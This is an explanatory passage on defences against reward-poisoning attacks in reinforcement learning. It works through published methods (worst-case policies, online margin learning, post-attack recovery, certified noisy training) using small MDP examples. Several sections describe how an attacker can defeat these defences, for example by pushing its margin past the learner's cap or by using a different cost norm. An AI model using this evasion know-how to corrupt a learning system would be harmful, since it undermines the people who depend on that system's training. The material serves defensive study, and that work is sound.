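Checking for implausible rewards doesn't always help. Under the smallest attack on the two-state MDP, the learner sees rewards of 0 for "stay" and 1 for "move", which both occur among the true rewards. If the learner can assume that the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible, it can work out which original rewards are possible and choose a policy that performs tolerably well under all of them. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic develop this defence in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*.

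### What a minimal attack leaves behind

The simplest example has one state and seven actions. Three actions have true rewards of 10, 9 and 3, and the other four are worth less than 7. The attacker wants the action worth 3 to lead by 1 and makes the smallest change in Euclidean norm that achieves this. It raises that action to 8, lowers the two better ones to 7, and leaves the other four alone because their rewards are already more than 1 below 8.

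Lowering the best action any further would require a larger change to the rewards without helping the attacker. Every action the attacker has lowered therefore ends up exactly at the margin, so the learner only has to suspect actions at the margin, though an untouched action might also happen to lie there.

The attacker's changes also sum to zero, since it added 5 to one action's reward and took 3 and 2 from the others. The smallest possible change must have this property, because shifting all three rewards equally wouldn't affect the margin. The three rewards therefore add up to 22 before and after the attack. A learner that picks one of the three actions at random earns 22/3, or about 7.3, on average, while a learner that maximizes the false rewards earns 3.

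### The defence as an optimization

For tasks with many states, the learner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho^{\pi}(R) \quad\text{such that}\quad \widehat R = \mathcal A(R,\pi^{\dagger},\varepsilon).$$

Here $\rho^{\pi}(R)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under rewards $R$, and $\mathcal A(R,\pi^{\dagger},\varepsilon)$ is the rewards that an attacker would report if the true rewards were $R$ and the target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ had to beat every other policy's score by $\varepsilon$. The learner can identify $\pi^{\dagger}$ because it is the best policy under the observed rewards $\widehat R$.

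Let $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time in which policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic prove that the possible original rewards are exactly

$$R=\widehat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\big(\psi^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi^{\dagger}}\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0,$$

where $\Theta$ contains the state-action pairs whose neighbour policy $\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}$ trails the target by exactly $\varepsilon$. Undoing the attack moves reward away from what the target policy does and toward what those neighbours do. The defence therefore looks for the policy with the highest poisoned score among those that can't lose from this shift:

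$$\max_{\psi}\ \langle\psi,\widehat R\rangle \quad\text{such that}\quad \big\langle\psi^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}-\psi^{\pi^{\dagger}},\,\psi\big\rangle\ge 0 \ \text{ for every } (s,a)\in\Theta.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. This optimization problem is a linear program, and its solution has a true score at least as high as its poisoned score. The learner can calculate the poisoned score, so it knows a guaranteed minimum for the true score.

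In the two-state MDP, "stay" lies exactly at the margin in both states. If the attacker treated the two states alike, the original rewards were $c$ for "stay" and $1-c$ for "move", for some $c\ge 0$. A learner that moves on a share $q$ of its steps then earns

$$q(1-c)+(1-q)c = q+c\,(1-2q)$$

per step. If $q$ is above one half, a large $c$ makes this as low as one likes. If $q$ is below one half, the worst case is $c=0$, which leaves only $q$. The best choice is to move and stay half the time each, which earns 0.5 whatever $c$ is. It also earns 0.5 if the attacker changed the two states by different amounts. The true value of $c$ is 1, so the poisoned policy of always moving earns 0 and the best policy earns 1.

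### When the learner doesn't know the margin

The learner usually doesn't know $\varepsilon$, so it sets a cap $\varepsilon_D$ on how large the margin might be. It then finds the smallest gap in score between the apparent best policy and any of its neighbours. If this gap is within the cap, the learner uses it as the margin. An attack always leaves some neighbour exactly at the margin, so the learner gets the same policy as if it had known $\varepsilon$. If the gap exceeds the cap, the learner treats the rewards as true.

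A cap below the attacker's margin therefore gives no protection, but a high cap can reduce the learner's reward when there is no attack. To resist the attack on the two-state MDP, the learner needs a cap of at least 0.95, the attacker's margin in score. Under the true rewards, always staying leads neighbouring policies by only 0.05. With this cap, the learner therefore treats the rewards as possibly poisoned, stays half the time as it does under attack, and earns 0.5 instead of 1.

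### How much of the damage it prevents

The 2021 version of the paper also measures an attack's influence, the gap in true score between the best policy and the one the learner adopts. If actions don't affect the next state, the influence with the defence is at most

$$\max\Big\{|S|\,\varepsilon,\ \ \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\dagger}+\tfrac{2|S|-1}{2}\,\varepsilon\Big\},$$

where $\Delta^{\dagger}$ is the influence without it. In the example with seven actions, $\Delta^{\dagger}$ is 7, so the bound is 4, and the actual influence is about 2.7. For large attacks, the defence removes about half the damage, and the researchers construct a case in which no defence can guarantee much more.

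If actions do affect the next state, a similar bound holds only under a condition on how the defence policy's actions overlap with those of the target policy and its neighbours. When the condition fails, the defence policy can be arbitrarily worse than the target policy under some original rewards, though the guarantee of a minimum score still holds.

The researchers tested the defence on the four-state chain and the nine-state navigation task from Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments, and on a version of Ma and colleagues' maze. In the chain, under the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defence's policy 0.03. The defence's policy differed from the target in only one state, where it went left 94% of the time. In the other two tasks, the defence scored clearly higher than the target whenever the cap was at least as large as the attacker's margin. For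 a 100-state chain, computing the defence took 1.8 seconds and computing the attack took 0.13 seconds.

### When the attacker breaks the assumptions

The defence depends on the attacker stopping exactly at the margin. In the example with seven actions, suppose the attacker lowers the best action's reward to 6.999 instead of 7. The program accepts deviations of at most 0.0001, so only the action worth 9 counts as having the smallest gap. The learner then alternates between that action and the target and earns 6 on average, less than its guaranteed 7.5.

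Noise has a similar effect. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack made the defence miss some suspicious actions and lowered its score, though it still did better than the target policy. Noise added before the attacker computed its changes did less harm. Accepting deviations of up to 0.1 helped with noise but lowered the score without it, because the learner then suspected actions that the attacker had not changed.

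An attacker who knows the learner's cap can push the margin in score above it. In the two-state MDP with a cap of 0.95, changing each reward by 1.05 instead of 1 raises the margin to 1.045. The learner then treats the false rewards as true, always moves and earns nothing. The attack's Euclidean size rises only from 2 to 2.1. Removing the cap would prevent this, but the learner would then hedge on clean data no matter how large the best policy's lead was.

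The learner must also know how the attacker measures cost:

- If the attacker minimizes the sum of absolute changes, a similar guarantee holds, and the learner can still compute the defence efficiently.
- If the attacker minimizes only the largest change, there are cases with no guarantee, because the attacker can alter other rewards by the same amount for free.
- If the learner knows only that the attacker uses some $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$, finding the best defence is NP-hard. But any policy that never takes the target action has a true score at least as high as its poisoned score.
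- If the cost can be anything, the poisoned rewards may reveal nothing about the original ones, and no defence has a guarantee.

Even an attacker who uses the Euclidean norm may not fit the model. Ma and colleagues' attacker measures the change over all the records in a dataset, so altering the rewards of actions with few records adds less to the total. Suppose the two-state dataset had 100 records of each "stay" and one of each "move". The smallest attack would raise the reward for "move" to about 1.98 and lower the reward for "stay" only to 0.98. The defence would still choose each action half the time, and its calculated guarantee would be 1.48 per step, but the learner would earn 0.5.

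### Learning how suspicious to be

A learner that faces the same attacker repeatedly can learn what margin to assume. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a game of $T$ rounds, each with new true rewards. The attacker picks a margin and poisons the rewards, with no limit on its budget. The learner sees the false rewards, guesses the margin, computes a worst-case policy and then observes that policy's true score. The attacker also learns, because after each round it sees the learner's policy, its guess and the probabilities it used to choose that guess.

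The learner uses Exp3, a no-regret algorithm that shifts probability toward the guesses that have scored well. With $D$ possible guesses, its total shortfall from the best fixed guess is at most of order $\sqrt{T D\ln D}$. For 20 guesses and 10,000 rounds, this is about 770, or 0.08 per round, ignoring a constant factor. If an adversary can choose the true rewards, no learner can improve on the $\sqrt T$ growth, even if it sees the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round. If the true rewards come from a fixed distribution, a learner with that information can do better. Its shortfall grows only as $\log T$ against an attacker with a fixed margin, and no faster than about $T^{1/3}$ against a broad class of attackers that learn.

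The learner also has to know how the attacker computes its changes. Nika and colleagues prove that a learner can fall behind by a constant amount per round if it ignores the poisoned rewards and relies on past true ones. The same can happen to a learner that uses the poisoned rewards without knowing the attack method, if the attacker can switch between two methods.

On the navigation task, the shortfall grew steadily both for a learner with no defence and for one that always guessed 0.5. It soon levelled off for Exp3 with 20 guesses to choose from. For Exp3 choosing directly among all 512 policies, without using the false rewards, it began to level off only very late.

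The method needs a trusted source for the true score after every round. A shop that trains on clicks might use its sales figures, but many systems have nothing comparable. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker and the learner choose at the same time, so it doesn't cover an attacker who sees the learner's guess before choosing.

### Recovering after the attack

Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, argue that resisting every attack in advance takes too many resources, so a learner should also be able to recover. They consider attackers who change physical settings during training, such as the slope of the ground. These attacks don't change how the settings affect movement, so an agent that already knows those effects only has to identify the real settings.

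Several agents train separately and send information about their environments to a central server. The server builds a shared model of the dynamics that can be adapted to any one environment with a small amount of data. Before deployment, a poisoned agent adapts this model using two episodes in the real environment, then improves its policy with experience simulated by the model.

In a test with ten agents on a 5×5 hilly grid, this method restored a poisoned policy, while an agent without the shared model failed to recover from the same amount of data. The method still worked, though slightly less well, when all ten agents had trained in poisoned environments. In that case, a simpler version that averaged the agents' models failed completely. The method also worked on CartPole after an attacker had changed the length of the pole.

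The attacker must be gone by deployment, because otherwise the adapted model would be a model of the poisoned environment. Xu and colleagues also assume a secure server and a known reward function, so their method can repair the effects of transition poisoning but not those of reward poisoning.

### Limiting what any attacker can do

Other defences don't depend on the attacker's goal but assume a limit on how much data it can change. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to training so that a few records can't affect the result much. They borrow this technique from differential privacy, which hides the contribution of any single person's data. If total rewards lie between 0 and $b$, an attacker who changes up to $r$ records leaves the learner with an expected total reward of at least

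$$e^{-\eta}\,(J-b\,\delta),$$

where $J$ is the expected total with clean data, and $\eta$ and $\delta$ measure how strongly $r$ records can affect training. With $b=100$, $J=80$, $\eta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.001$, the learner keeps at least 48. In their experiments, they could guarantee at least half the original performance with up to 7% of the data poisoned. An earlier method could do so only up to 0.008%. They can also certify that the learner's action in a given state stays the same, which would stop an attacker from teaching it a different one there.

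A limit on the number of changed records suits sparse attacks better than attacks that change many records. In Ma and colleagues' vehicle experiment, the attack that minimized the sum of changes altered 10 of 400 rewards, or 2.5%. The Euclidean attack on the two-state dataset alters every record, so a certificate that covers changes to only a small share of the data would not cover it.

Sasnauskas and colleagues train a transformer that learns new tasks from its recent interactions. During training, simulated attackers falsify a fraction of its rewards, and it learns to predict the best action anyway. On one-state tasks, it did better against a trained attacker than standard algorithms designed for false rewards, and the results carried over to adaptive attackers and to MDPs. The attackers had no target policy, so the experiments don't show whether it would resist an attacker with one.

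The defences differ in what they require and in what they cost when nobody attacks:

| Defence | What the learner needs | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case policy (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic) | Transition probabilities, the attacker's norm and a cap on its margin | Half the reward in the two-state MDP, but nothing if the best policy's lead exceeds the cap |
| Learned margin (Nika and colleagues) | The attack method and the true score after every round | A total loss that grows as $\sqrt T$ |
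| Recovery (Xu and colleagues) | A secure server, known rewards and a clean environment at deployment | Sharing information during training, plus two episodes |
| Noisy training (Liu and colleagues) | A limit on how many records the attacker changes | Usually some performance, because of the noise |
| Training against attackers (Sasnauskas and colleagues) | Clean practice tasks with known best actions | Extra training |

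### What designers can do beforehand

Designers can choose a learning algorithm that tolerates some false rewards. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) covers the case where each reward is false with a fixed probability below one half. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes a learner whose regret grows in proportion to a known limit on the total corruption.

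They can also restrict rewards to a fixed range, as the results of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues suggest, and leave larger gaps between good and bad actions, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

Larger gaps also reduce what a learner loses by using the worst-case defence. If "stay" in the two-state MDP were worth 20 instead of 1, always staying would score 1 higher than its neighbours. A learner with a cap of 0.95 would then treat clean rewards as true and lose nothing, but would still hedge against any minimal attack whose margin was within the cap.
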